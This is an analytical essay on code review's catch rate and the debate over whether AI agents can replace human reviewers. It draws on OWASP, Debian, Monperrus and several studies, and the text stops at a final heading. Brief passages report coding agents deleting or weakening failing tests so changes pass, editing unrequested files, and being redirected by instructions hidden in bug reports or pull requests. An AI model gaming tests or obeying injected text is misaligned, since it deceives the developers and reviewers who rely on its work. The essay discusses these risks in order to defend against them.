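# Code review as a check on errors, and what AI coding agents are doing to it

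## What code review is and how its catch rate is measured

Code review is the examination of a proposed software change by someone or something other than its author, before the change becomes part of the program. Usually, a second programmer reads the change, asks questions, points out mistakes and either accepts it or sends it back. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team and keeps its style consistent, but people do it mainly to find mistakes. When Bacchelli and Bird, in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013), asked 873 programmers and testers at Microsoft why they reviewed code, more of them ranked finding defects first than any other reason. How well review finds mistakes matters more now that AI systems can write changes faster than people can read them, and can also review them.

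A defect is a fault that makes software behave wrongly, such as a crash, a bill with the wrong total, or a page that shows one customer another customer's address. Reviewers also object to maintainability issues, which make code harder to read or change but leave its behaviour correct, such as a misleading name or the same ten lines copied into three files. A review can produce a dozen useful remarks about maintainability and still miss a defect.

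### From edit to release

In an invented example, an online shop gives a discount on orders above 100 euros, and the manager wants orders of exactly 100 euros to qualify too. A programmer makes a separate working copy of the code, called a branch, and edits the rule for the checkout page. She does not know that the program that prints invoices has its own copy of the rule. Nobody else has seen her change yet, but if it is released as is, customers who spend exactly 100 euros will see one price at checkout and a higher one on the invoice.

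She then opens a pull request, a proposal to change the shared code base, which colleagues can comment on, approve, merge or reject. The layout on GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, is typical. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, one tab shows the author's description and the discussion, and another shows the successive saved steps of the work. In the description, the author states what she believes she has changed. Here she mentions only the checkout page.

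Automated tests run next. These small programs feed the code fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The reviewer sees a list of passes and failures and, in another tab, any alerts from tools that scan the code for known kinds of weakness. Passes show only that the code behaves correctly in the cases somebody thought to test. The shop's tests for checkout orders of 99, 100 and 101 euros all pass.

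The reviewer now reads the change, mainly through the diff, which shows the lines the author removed and added, and can comment on any of them. Here the diff contains one altered comparison, which is correct. The invoice program does not appear because nobody changed it, so to catch the defect the reviewer has to remember the second copy of the rule or go looking for it. This is consistent with Bacchelli and Bird's interviews, in which the programmers they watched at work described understanding the change as their main difficulty.

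Merging a change means accepting it into the shared code base. Many projects allow this only after the change meets certain conditions. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* lists the common ones as at least one approving review from another collaborator and a pass on every required test. The merge button stays disabled until the pull request meets them. Some teams also sort changes into risk tiers, which determine how many people must approve. For example, a spelling correction on a help page might need no approvers, and a change that affects payments might need two.

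Merged code reaches users when it is released, sometimes within minutes and sometimes months later in a batch. Reviewers usually stop following a change before then. If a customer complains about an invoice, somebody has to trace the resulting bug report to the change that caused the fault. The team can then fix the fault with another change or undo (revert) the original. The invoice fault is called an escaped defect because it passed every check and reached users.

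### Inspections, peer review and coding agents

The first form of code review to be measured systematically was the formal inspection, which Michael Fagan introduced at IBM and described in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976). An inspection has assigned roles (a moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester), individual preparation, a meeting at which one member talks the others through every piece of logic, and a written record of each error by type and severity. Modern peer review is its lightweight successor and is now standard in industry and open source. Bacchelli and Bird characterise it as informal, supported by a software tool, and regular. Reviewers read the code when it suits them, usually without a meeting. An inspection produced a count of errors that a manager could compare with later test results, whereas a pull request leaves a thread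 of comments that somebody has to read and classify before counting errors.

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes, runs and repairs code over many steps with little human direction. Given the shop manager's request in plain English, an agent would search the code base for the discount rule, edit it, run the tests, read any error messages, try again until the tests passed, and open a pull request with a description it had written. It might well do better than the programmer in the example, since searching the whole code base could turn up the invoice program's copy of the rule. An AI reviewer is an AI system that examines a change and comments on it, blocks it or approves it. Neither changes the order of the steps, but agents can greatly increase the review load, which is the amount of change that reaches one reviewer in a given time. This is because a programmer can run several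 agents at once, while the colleague who reviews the results has no more working hours than before.

### The catch rate

The natural measure of review as a check on errors is its catch rate, the share of the defects present in a change that the review finds:

catch rate = defects found by review ÷ all defects present when the review began

Fagan called the same ratio "error detection efficiency". An example with assumed numbers shows why it matters. Suppose a month's changes contain 100 defects. Review catches 60 per cent of them, tests catch half of the remaining 40, and 20 reach users. If the team then starts using coding agents and the volume of code doubles, the number of defects might also double, to 200. The reviewers have to skim, and their catch rate falls to 15 per cent. They find 30 defects and miss 170, tests again catch half of those, and 85 reach users.

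In general, if a change set holds D defects, review catches a share r and tests catch a share t of what review leaves, the number that escape is

escaped defects = D × (1 − r) × (1 − t)

The formula separates the effects of the two changes. Doubling the volume while the catch rate stayed at 60 per cent would have let 40 defects escape, and the fall in the catch rate alone would have let through 42.5 on average. The two effects multiply, so the team ends with more than four times as many escaped defects as before. To get back to 20 escaped defects from 200 with the same tests, the reviewers would need to catch 80 per cent, compared with the original 60. The example also assumes that tests still catch half of the defects that review misses. They may catch more than half if the defects that a hurried reviewer misses are mostly simple, but none if those defects are like the one in the invoice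 program, which no test covers.

The catch rate calculation must also account for the order of the checks. Most teams run the tests before a person looks at the change. If the tests remove 50 of the 100 defects first, a reviewer with a 60 per cent catch rate finds 30 of the remaining 50, and the same 20 escape. Dividing those 30 by the original 100 would give a catch rate of 30 per cent, even though the reviewer is as good as before. This is why the definition counts only defects present "when the review began".

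The harder problem is the denominator, because nobody ever has a full list of the defects in a real program. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) state in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that no one can count the total before the system has been in operation for a while. So people wait and add up the defects that appear. ISTQB, the international board that certifies software testers, defines a standard measure of this sort in its *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing*. Its "defect detection percentage" is the number of defects found at one stage, divided by that number plus any found afterwards by other means. Fagan's best-known figure, 82 per cent for a program at an insurance company, has a denominator of this kind, counted through testing and six months of use.

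This kind of catch rate can only fall over time. In the first example above, review found 60 defects, tests found 20, and 20 escaped. If users report 5 of the escaped defects in the first month, the measured catch rate is then 60 out of 85, or 71 per cent. It falls to the true 60 per cent only when all 20 have been found, and some never are, because the faulty line runs once in ten years or because users tolerate the result and don't report it. Published catch rates of this kind are therefore best read as upper limits, and two of them are comparable only if the people who produced them looked for defects for about as long and about as hard.

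Fagan also used the catch rate to estimate how many errors an inspection missed. If a team's inspections usually catch half the errors, and an inspection of one module finds 10, then about 10 remain. The estimate helps a team decide which modules to test more, but it assumes the usual rate applied to that inspection. If reviewers find only two errors, the module may have few errors, or the reviewers may have been tired and missed some.

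### Estimating the total from two reviewers

A method called capture-recapture can estimate the total number of defects, the denominator of the catch rate, without waiting for users to report them. It comes from biology, where researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and count how many of the marked ones turn up in a second catch. Researchers at Bell Labs first applied it to inspections of software requirements and designs, with reviewers in place of traps and defects in place of animals.

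Suppose reviewers A and B read the same change without consulting each other. A finds 20 defects, B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. B has thus found 10 of A's 20, or half. If A's defects are a fair sample of all the defects, then B has found about half of everything, and since B found 15, the total must be about 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the two found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different defects, so an estimated 5 remain, and their combined catch rate is an estimated 25 out of 30, or 83 per cent.

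The estimate is accurate only if the sample is fair. Suppose the change really contains 50 defects, of which 30 are visible to a careful reader and 20, like the fault in the invoice program, are ones neither reviewer could find. A finds two thirds of the visible defects and B independently finds half, which gives lists of 20 and 15 with 10 in common. These are the same numbers as in the first example, so the estimate is again 30, but the pair's true catch rate is 25 out of 50. The method estimates only how many defects these two reviewers could find, and it would still give 30 if there were 200 invisible ones.

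Blind spots need not be total to do damage. Write a for A's chance of finding a particular defect and b for B's chance of finding the same one. With N defects in all, the estimate then comes out at roughly

N × (average of a × average of b) ÷ (average of a × b)

When both reviewers find the same defects easy and the same ones hard, a and b rise and fall together, so the average of their product is larger than the product of their averages and the estimate falls short of N. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the shortfall by simulation. In one set of runs, a document had 30 defects, and each of two inspectors had a 45 per cent chance of finding an easy defect and a 5 per cent chance of finding a hard one. When all 30 defects were easy, the median estimate was 3 per cent too low. It was 33 per cent too low when 10 were hard,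 and 60 per cent too low when 20 were hard. The estimate would also fall short for two AI reviewers that tend to miss the same defects.

The formula can also overestimate the number of defects. If A looks only for security faults and B only for slow code, their lists will barely overlap, and an overlap of 2 instead of 10 would raise the estimate from 30 to 150. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's variant avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end, and gives 29.5 rather than 30 in the example. It does almost nothing to correct for shared blind spots. In the simulation with 20 hard defects, its median estimate was still 57 per cent too low.

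In studies of human readers, capture-recapture mostly underestimates the number of defects. Briand and colleagues took data from professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center who had read requirements documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects, and compared several estimation formulas with the true totals. The formulas generally gave estimates that were too low, and with fewer than four readers, Briand and colleagues judged none of them satisfactory. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the plain method underestimated the remaining faults, and proposed a correction based on experience. El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that a team may only need to decide whether to inspect again, and a rough estimate can be enough to make that decision correctly. If the team wants at least 57 per cent of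 defects found, and reviewers have found 20 of 30, the team would correctly conclude that it had met its target even if it estimated the total at 24. This supports using the method to manage inspections, but not to measure catch rates. The method also can't be used on a pull request with a single reviewer, because it relies on overlap between reviewers' findings.

The remaining option is to plant a known number of defects, which makes the approach attractive for experiments. ISTQB's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* (2021) calls this "fault seeding". If a team plants 20 defects and review finds 15 of them, the catch rate on planted defects is 75 per cent, and if review also finds 30 real ones, the estimated real total is 40. How well the result applies to real defects depends on how closely the planted ones resemble them. Critics cited by Briand and colleagues argued that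 planted defects are much easier to find, in which case the method would overstate the catch rate on real ones.

### Two figures that are not catch rates

Because catch rates are hard to obtain, people often quote easier figures instead, such as the share of review comments that concern defects. Bacchelli and Bird put this share at 14 per cent in a sample from Microsoft. That is a percentage of comments, not of defects, so it doesn't show how many defects the reviewers missed. If a change contains 10 defects, a reviewer who finds 7 of them and makes 43 other comments about names and layout has a defect share of 14 per cent and a catch rate of 70 per cent. A reviewer who makes only one comment, about a real defect, has a defect share of 100 per cent and a catch rate of 10 per cent.

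The other is the revert rate, the share of merged changes that somebody later undoes. Companies can calculate it from their records, and they often use it as a stand-in for escaped defects. Suppose a team merges 500 changes, 20 defects escape, and the team reverts 10 changes, a revert rate of 2 per cent. Suppose also that 4 of those reverts fixed escaped defects and the other 6 had different causes, such as a cancelled feature or a clash with someone else's work. The team fixed the remaining 16 escaped defects with new changes or has not noticed them yet. If it starts fixing every defect with a new change instead of a revert, the revert rate drops to 1.2 per cent, but the same number of defects reach users. The rate can also fall because authors make fewer mistakes or tests improve, so a team can have a low revert rate even if its reviewers catch nothing.

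## The case for a human reviewer on every change

The most cautious policy for AI-written code is to have a person review every change. Under this policy, a change may enter the shared code base only after a person other than its author has read, understood and approved it. Automated tests and AI reviewers may help that person but can't replace them.

The case for a human reviewer on every change rests on four things the reviewer is supposed to add: independence from the author, a named person accountable for the decision, a team that still understands its own system, and an obstacle to anyone trying to add harmful code unnoticed. Someone can accept this case and still concede that an AI reviewer finds more defects than a tired colleague does.

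### What OWASP and Debian ask for

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, sets out this position in detail in its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*. It tells teams to assign a human owner to every AI-generated change, require a developer's explicit approval before merging it, and record who approved what. Approval means that "the developer has reviewed and understood the change". OWASP also says teams should not deploy AI-generated code "that no human has reviewed and approved" or treat an AI reviewer's approval "as a substitute for human review". The advice binds only organisations that choose to adopt it.

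OWASP's advice also gives a reason to review every change instead of only those that look dangerous. Coding agents regularly alter files nobody asked them to touch, such as tests, build settings and the lists of outside components a program uses. OWASP warns reviewers not to assume that these edits are harmless because they look routine. A team that exempted routine-looking changes from review would let these edits through unchecked.

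Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, adopted a rule on AI-assisted contributions by a vote in August 2026. Its developers ranked eight proposals, from a ban on AI-written contributions to permission with conditions. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records that the ban needed a three-to-one majority and got 144 votes against 257. The winning text, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", beat every other proposal head-to-head. Under it, contributors "are expected to understand, review, test, and, where appropriate, modify AI-assisted output" before they include it in Debian, and they remain accountable for what they submit. The text encourages them to disclose their use of AI but doesn't require it.

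*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) cites OWASP and Debian as requiring human review of all pull requests. This overstates Debian's adopted text, which requires contributors to review what the AI produced but does not require a second person to review it. OWASP's wording is stricter, but it also leaves open whether the developer who approves a change may be the one who ran the agent.

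When a developer prompts an agent and reads its code, that reading counts as a review if the agent is the author, because the developer is then a second party. If the agent is only a tool, the developer is the author and nobody else has checked the change. OWASP tells developers to treat AI "as a tool, not a colleague", which fits the second interpretation. Under that interpretation, the position requires one more person than either text clearly does.

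Written AI policies are still uncommon. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found them in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred projects on GitHub. Of those 118 policies, 74 per cent, or about 87, required human involvement, which can mean less than review by a second person.

### Independence from the author

An author who checks her own work is likely to repeat the misunderstanding that caused the mistake. Suppose the manager of the online shop wants the 100-euro threshold to apply to the price of the goods, and the coding agent applies it to the total including delivery. The agent writes tests that also include delivery, so they pass. Asking the agent to check again may not help, because it would check the code against the same misreading of the request. A colleague who knows how the shop calculates discounts could spot the mistake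 immediately.

Suppose an agent's changes contain 40 defects, of which 30 are slips and 10 are misreadings of what somebody wanted. The agent checks its work and removes 24 of the slips but none of the misreadings, so 16 defects remain. A second self-check that is just as good at finding slips would remove about 5 of the last 6, leaving about 11 defects. If a colleague reviewed the changes instead and found only half of the 16 defects, including half of the misreadings, 8 would remain. The colleague is much worse at finding slips but removes more defects, because most of those left after the first check are misreadings, which the agent can't see.

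OWASP warns that agents sometimes get a change to pass by deleting the failing test, weakening it, or rewriting it to expect the faulty behaviour, though it gives no figures for how often this happens. It also warns that tests provide no independent assurance when the agent that wrote them also wrote the code.

In practice, many changes have no second reader. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that 40.1 per cent of agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects were examined only by the developer who had invoked the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5 per cent. But the comparison depends on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer, in which case agent-written changes are reviewed more often than human-written ones, or as the author, in which case they are reviewed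 less often.

Independence is a good reason to have a second reader, but a weaker reason to require a human one. Two people from the same team can share a blind spot, as when neither remembers that the invoice program has its own copy of the discount rule. An AI reviewer might be independent enough if it doesn't miss the same things as the AI author. A more plausible advantage of a human colleague is knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as what the manager meant.

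Human reviewers also have less idea where to look for errors when an AI agent wrote the change. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, a 2026 study of how developers review AI-written changes, notes that a reviewer can learn a human author's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and partly random. A reviewer who knows that a colleague is careless about dates can check the dates closely. With less to guide her, she needs longer to review an agent's change properly.

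### A person who answers for the change

*Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) defines accountability as the expectation of being held responsible for one's actions and having to explain them to others. Accountability could reduce defects because an author who expects a colleague to read her code may take more care before she submits it, and a reviewer whose name is on the approval may read the code more closely.

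To find out how this works, Alami and colleagues interviewed 16 software engineers and then ran four focus groups with 23 participants in February 2024. In the first hour of each session, participants reviewed prepared code together in assigned roles, such as junior developer or team lead. In the second hour, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had submitted from their own work.

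The engineers said in interviews that they cared about the quality of their code because of personal standards, professional integrity, pride and reputation. When colleagues reviewed the code, that individual responsibility became shared. Authors had to justify their decisions to the group, and reviewers took on some responsibility for the result. This exchange broke down when the reviewer was ChatGPT, and Alami and colleagues conclude that "one cannot be accountable to an LLM".

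The breakdown came partly from doubts about the tool's quality. Those doubts may have faded, because AI reviewers are now much better than the early-2024 chatbot, which was given one file and a two-sentence instruction. The lack of reciprocity is harder to fix, because even a more capable AI reviewer would have no reputation among colleagues to protect.

The evidence is also thin because the focus groups consisted of freelancers playing roles for two hours, and the study recorded only what they said about their sense of responsibility. *Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025), a later study, softens the conclusion. It reports that engineers whose code an AI system reviewed still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards instead of to their team. AI review therefore seems to remove one motive for care and leave another in place. Neither study shows how many defects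 the lost motive used to prevent.

Accountability also matters after the merge, when a customer complains and somebody has to find out why. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries and found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests as such, but wanted a limited scope, a stated reason for the change, evidence beyond the automated tests, a contributor who answered questions, and an identifiable person responsible for the code once it was in use. A conscientious author could supply all of this alone, so the survey better supports requiring a named owner for every change, as Debian does, than requiring an independent reviewer.

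Critics reply that approving a change without reading it provides accountability only in the sense that the company can see from the log whom to blame. It doesn't make a defect any less likely to reach users. OWASP's definition would make such an approval false, because the developer has neither reviewed nor understood the change, but the log entry looks the same as one for a real review.

This objection seems right, and it applies when changes arrive faster than reviewers can read them. A reviewer who has two hours a day and needs ten minutes for each change can honestly approve 12. If agents and their users submit 40, either 28 wait or the reviewer approves some without reviewing them properly. To be consistent, a defender of the rule has to say that the 28 should wait, or that the company should hire more reviewers or submit fewer changes. That position is coherent, but it gives up much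 of the speed that companies bought the agents for. If a company adopts the rule and keeps its deadlines, reviewers will probably approve changes they haven't read.

A team can test whether an approval is real by asking the reviewer to explain the change. It can ask the author too, but in a survey by Newman and colleagues at a large software company, 49 per cent of respondents said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, while 26 per cent said this happened less often.

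### Shared understanding of the code

Programs need repairs for years after they are written, often after the original author has left. If every change has a human author and a human reviewer, at least two people have looked at each part of the system, so one can leave without taking all the knowledge of it. If one agent writes a change and another approves it, possibly nobody has looked at it. If so, that may not matter while agents can fix whatever breaks, but when they can't, the team has to read the code for the first time before repairing it.

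Practitioners have long valued review for this reason and, according to *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, also for shared ownership of the code and informal mentoring. Matthias Geiger, who proposed the ban that Debian voted on, raised the same worry. He argued that newcomers who depend on AI do not learn how Debian's packages work, and so cannot take over from experienced developers who burn out. His proposal lost, but a volunteer project that needs successors has reason to take the argument seriously.

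The best experimental evidence is about people who write code with AI. It comes from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had little commercial interest in the result. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each programmer had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. A randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write correct solutions to both tasks. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

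The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to practice, because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to work out the causes themselves. Those with AI were not significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

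This result suggests that a developer who hands a task to an agent may not understand the resulting change well enough to be the only person checking it, which strengthens the case for another reader. But it also suggests that people learn by struggling with errors, which a reviewer reading a finished diff mostly doesn't do. The gap between the groups was smallest on the questions about reading code. Reviewing an agent's work may therefore preserve less understanding than the position assumes, and in Newman and colleagues' survey, half of the respondents already found review less valuable for learning new approaches than before. The trial can't settle this, because it tested code authors on a small library within about an hour, and nobody in it reviewed anyone else's code.

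People who would drop the human reviewer also reply that agents can explain code on demand. A programmer repairing an unfamiliar module can ask an agent to describe it instead of trying to remember a diff she skimmed two years earlier. The trial gives this reply some support. Four participants had the assistant write the code, pasted it in, and averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Two others had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They averaged 86 per cent and took only about four and a half minutes longer.

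Groups of four and two people are far too small to establish the size of the effect. The participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the two who asked questions may have been more curious or more able. Still, explanations probably help someone who reads them at least somewhat, and most people who have learned a code base from a patient colleague would agree.

When explanations are available only on demand, nothing prompts anyone to ask for them. The four who pasted the code could have asked the same assistant the same questions. A required review gives one person a reason to ask while the change is still easy to reject. That person can also check the explanation against what the team wanted. In the shop example, the agent might accurately explain that the discount applies to the total including delivery, but only a reader who knew what the manager intended would recognize this as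 the defect. The reply is therefore a better argument for giving reviewers AI-written explanations than for removing the reviewers.

### Deliberately harmful changes

Review can guard against deliberate harm as well as accidental defects if it enforces separation of duties, the principle that no one person should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. In a bank, for example, one employee enters a large payment and another releases it. In software, the equivalent rule is that authors cannot approve their own changes. A dishonest programmer then has to recruit or deceive a colleague, and a thief who has stolen one programmer's password needs another programmer's as well.

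Coding agents can introduce harmful changes even when every employee is honest. OWASP warns that an agent may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads, such as a bug report or a web page. A developer who asks for a repair could then get an unrequested change along with it, submitted under his own name. He may not notice, because many developers give agents all of their own permissions and let them act without asking for confirmation. Requiring a second person's approval gives someone who took no part in producing the change a chance to ask why a repair to the checkout page also alters the password settings.

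Separation of duties works only if deceiving one party does not also deceive the other. An AI reviewer with its own account would satisfy a rule that counts accounts, but that does not guarantee it meets this condition. Suppose an attack fools each of two checkers one time in ten. If their failures are independent, the attack gets past both one time in a hundred, but if whatever fools the first always fools the second, the second checker adds nothing and the rate stays at one in ten.

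An attacker can try to manipulate an AI reviewer through the pull request it reads, since the attacker may have written part of it. OWASP therefore advises teams to treat one agent's output as untrusted when they pass it to another, and to check that hostile text in a pull request has not influenced a review agent's comments. Many AI tools also take standing instructions from files in the code base, and an author who could change those files without approval would in effect be both author and reviewer. OWASP recommends requiring explicit approval for any change to these files and giving review agents minimal permissions. These precautions make an AI reviewer safer, but OWASP still does not let its approval replace a person's.

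Human reviewers can be deceived too, and an attacker can hide a change where they are least likely to look. According to OWASP, "the most common review failure mode in agentic coding" is that reviewers concentrate on the requested change and miss other files the agent altered. OWASP gives no data for that ranking, but the failure is easy to imagine in a pull request that touches forty files. It recommends reading every file in an agent-written pull request individually, without relying on the description, and assigning specific reviewers to sensitive files. This means a lot of reading for a team whose agents open dozens of pull requests a day.

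## The case for replacing human reviewers with agents

A team that receives dozens of agent-written pull requests a day could also decide that people should stop reading most of them. Martin Monperrus, a computer scientist at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argues for this in *The End of Code Review* (2026). He proposes that one agent should review what another writes, and that a person should step in only when the reviewing agent is unsure or the change is risky. His paper reports no new experiment and relies on earlier work, some of which supports his conclusions less well than he suggests.

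Monperrus thinks an agent's approval is enough for ordinary features, bug fixes, dependency updates and refactoring. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, novel architectural choices, and regulated code for which a named person is legally accountable. This position is close to approval by risk tier.

### Whether agents can do what reviewers do

Monperrus first claims that agents can serve every goal of code review faster and more cheaply than people. The goals, which he takes from Bacchelli and Bird, are finding defects, enforcing style, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes.

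On defects, he points out that a person reads a diff, while an agent can also load the whole file, the tests, the documentation and the history of every function involved, then write a fix and run the tests. His case on style is easy to accept because automatic checkers have handled much of style review for years. He proposes that agents spread knowledge by writing explanations when a change is merged. But he makes no separate argument about team awareness, and he later concedes that companies may lose informal conversations between colleagues and would need pair programming and mentoring to replace them. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can serve every goal.

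Monperrus's main evidence of agents' ability comes from SWE-bench, a set of real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives a report and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see. He reports that the best systems went from solving under 2 per cent of the tasks to over 70 per cent in about two years, and he puts the current figure above 80 per cent.

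OpenAI created the most widely used version, the 500-problem SWE-bench Verified, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, about four months before Monperrus's paper. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons. Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models did not solve consistently, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their published fixes, so the models had seen them in training.

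These faults distort scores in opposite directions. About 82 of the 500 problems are faulty, so if none of those could be solved from the description alone, a perfect agent would score about 84 per cent. An agent that remembers published fixes could score higher than its skill deserves. The research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed". A score above 80 per cent is therefore weak evidence of how well agents program, though these faults don't show that agents program badly.

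Even without these faults, SWE-bench would test the wrong skill. Each task begins with a report that something is wrong, whereas a reviewer gets a change that looks finished and has to notice any problems. An agent's score doesn't measure how many defects the agent would miss in another agent's change, or how often it would object to correct code.

Monperrus cites two papers as evidence that AI review comments are comparable in quality to those of trained human reviewers. One, *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training* (2022), describes a small model called CodeReviewer. Six professional programmers scored its comments on 100 code changes, giving them an average of 3.60 out of 5 for how informative they were and 3.20 for relevance. These scores were about 20 per cent better than those of earlier models. The programmers also scored the comments human reviewers had written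 on the same changes, but the results table omits those scores, so it can't support a comparison with people.

The other citation appears to be a mistake. Monperrus credits "Automated code review in practice" to Pornprasit and Tantithamthavorn, but the study with that title is by Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024). They studied whether an AI reviewer was useful at Beko, a home appliance maker, and how it affected speed and workload, but not whether it matched trained reviewers. Developers marked 73.8 per cent of its comments as resolved, though it also produced faulty and irrelevant ones. Both papers tested models much weaker than today's agents, so they are poor evidence for or against Monperrus's current proposal.

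### Human review of agents' code as a dead end

Monperrus's second claim is that companies can't settle on having agents write code while people must review it. The first of his two reasons is that such reviews provide no real assurance. An agent can produce hundreds of lines of plausible code with errors that are hard to see on a screen. The tests pass and a careful reading would take too long, so the reviewer approves the code, and the company wrongly believes it has a safeguard.

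Monperrus cites a two-page Microsoft paper from 2015 to support the claim that people rubber-stamp agent-written code in this way. The paper argued that code reviews seldom find bugs, but it couldn't have covered reviews of agent-written code because coding agents didn't exist yet. Newman and colleagues provide better evidence. In their survey, 47 per cent of respondents said their reviews were now more often less thorough than they wanted, while 19 per cent said this happened less often. Some of the developers they interviewed also described colleagues approving changes as a formality. These findings make Monperrus's claim plausible, but a hurried review can still catch some defects.

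He also argues that human review stops being an independent check once an agent writes the code. That seems wrong, since a person is at least as independent of an agent as of a colleague. If his account of rubber-stamping is right, human review is a weak check, but it is still useful if it catches misreadings that agents miss.

The second reason is that human review doesn't scale. Suppose a team's reviewers can properly read 20 changes a day, and agents raise the number of new changes from 18 a day to 30. The queue grows by 10 every working day. After four weeks 200 changes are waiting, and a new one has to wait ten working days. The team can slow the agents down, find more reviewers or read less carefully, and Monperrus expects it to read less carefully.

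Adding AI reviewers may not shorten the queue if a person still has to read everything. In a study by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review did not find it easier to keep up with the volume. Monperrus would predict this result, although the developers with the most to review may simply have been the most likely to try AI.

### Whether review now costs more than it is worth

Third, Monperrus claims that mandatory human review is no longer worth the time it takes. He says that review takes up 10 to 15 per cent of developers' working hours, citing a case study at Google, and that developers routinely wait more than a day for useful feedback. Cihan and colleagues take lower figures from Google's case study, with developers reviewing for 3.2 hours a week (8 per cent of a 40-hour week) and waiting a median of under four hours for approval. They list median waits of 14.7 to 20.8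 hours for other teams and companies. But review time may have risen since then. The median respondent to Newman and colleagues' 2026 survey reported reviewing for 6 to 10 hours a week, which is 15 to 25 per cent of a 40-hour week.

The benefit is harder to estimate. Considering only defects, and ignoring any later tests, it is worth having a person review a change after an agent has done so if

d × (1 − a) × h × L > C

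Here d is the average number of defects in a change, a is the agent's catch rate, h is the share of the remaining defects that the person finds, L is the average loss from an escaped defect, and C is the cost of the human review, including delay. Suppose a change contains 0.2 defects on average, the agent catches 70 per cent of them, the person finds 30 per cent of the rest, and the review costs 50 euros. The person then finds an average of 0.018 defects per change, so the review pays for itself if an escaped defect costs more than about 2,800 euros on average. If the agent's catch rate rises to 90 per cent and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 8,300 euros.

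Monperrus essentially argues that as agents improve, human reviewers find fewer additional defects, but their time costs as much as before. He says that the crossover point has already been reached, but he doesn't estimate any of these quantities. Whether human review is worth its cost also depends on the change. A mistake on a help page would rarely cost 2,800 euros, but one in the payment code could cost far more.

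AI review creates work of its own, because a person or another agent has to deal with the reviewer's comments, including the wrong ones. At Beko, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes after the company introduced an AI review tool, although Monperrus describes AI review as instantaneous. This doesn't refute his proposal, since the tool worked alongside human reviewers and the trend differed between projects.

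### Missed defects and shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that an AI reviewer may silently approve a change that a person would have questioned. His main answer is to run several agents, ideally with different models and instructions, and to merge only if they all agree.

How much multiple agents help depends on whether they miss the same defects. Three agents that each find 70 of 100 defects would together miss about 3 if their misses were independent, but at least 20 if all three missed the same 20. Monperrus cites no study that shows which case is closer to reality for code review. Developers surveyed by Newman and colleagues rated multiple agents or repeated passes as one of the most helpful ways to improve AI review, but some interviewees said that these sometimes caught the same issues.

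Requiring agreement also causes false alarms. If each of three agents independently objects to 10 per cent of sound changes, together they hold up 27 per cent. About 11 of 40 sound changes in a day would then go to a person. The reviewer who has time for 12 a day could check those, so the proposal could still save a lot of reading.

Monperrus's other answer is that agents should abstain when they are unsure, and should give confidence estimates that match how often they are right. A team could test the estimates by checking whether only about 5 per cent of the changes that an agent called 95 per cent certain to be sound turned out to contain a defect. Monperrus cites general research on whether language models can predict if their answers are correct, but no test of this kind on code review. He is proposing this for future systems, writing that reviewing agents "should be trained and evaluated"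 to abstain.

Abstention is hard to get right when an agent misreads the request. An agent that takes the shop's discount to apply to the total including delivery may be confident, because nothing in the code contradicts it. Monperrus would leave a change to people if its correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. But an agent that doesn't know such a requirement exists can't tell that it should call a person. I think this is the most serious gap in his proposal.

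He also concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of security fault that models from the same family tend to write. He proposes using specialised security models, which have beaten traditional scanning tools on benchmarks. Those results don't establish whether the specialised models catch faults written by related models, which would have to be tested on agent-written code. He says that no complete defence exists against instructions hidden in a pull request to manipulate the reviewing agent.

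### Companies that don't require people to read the code

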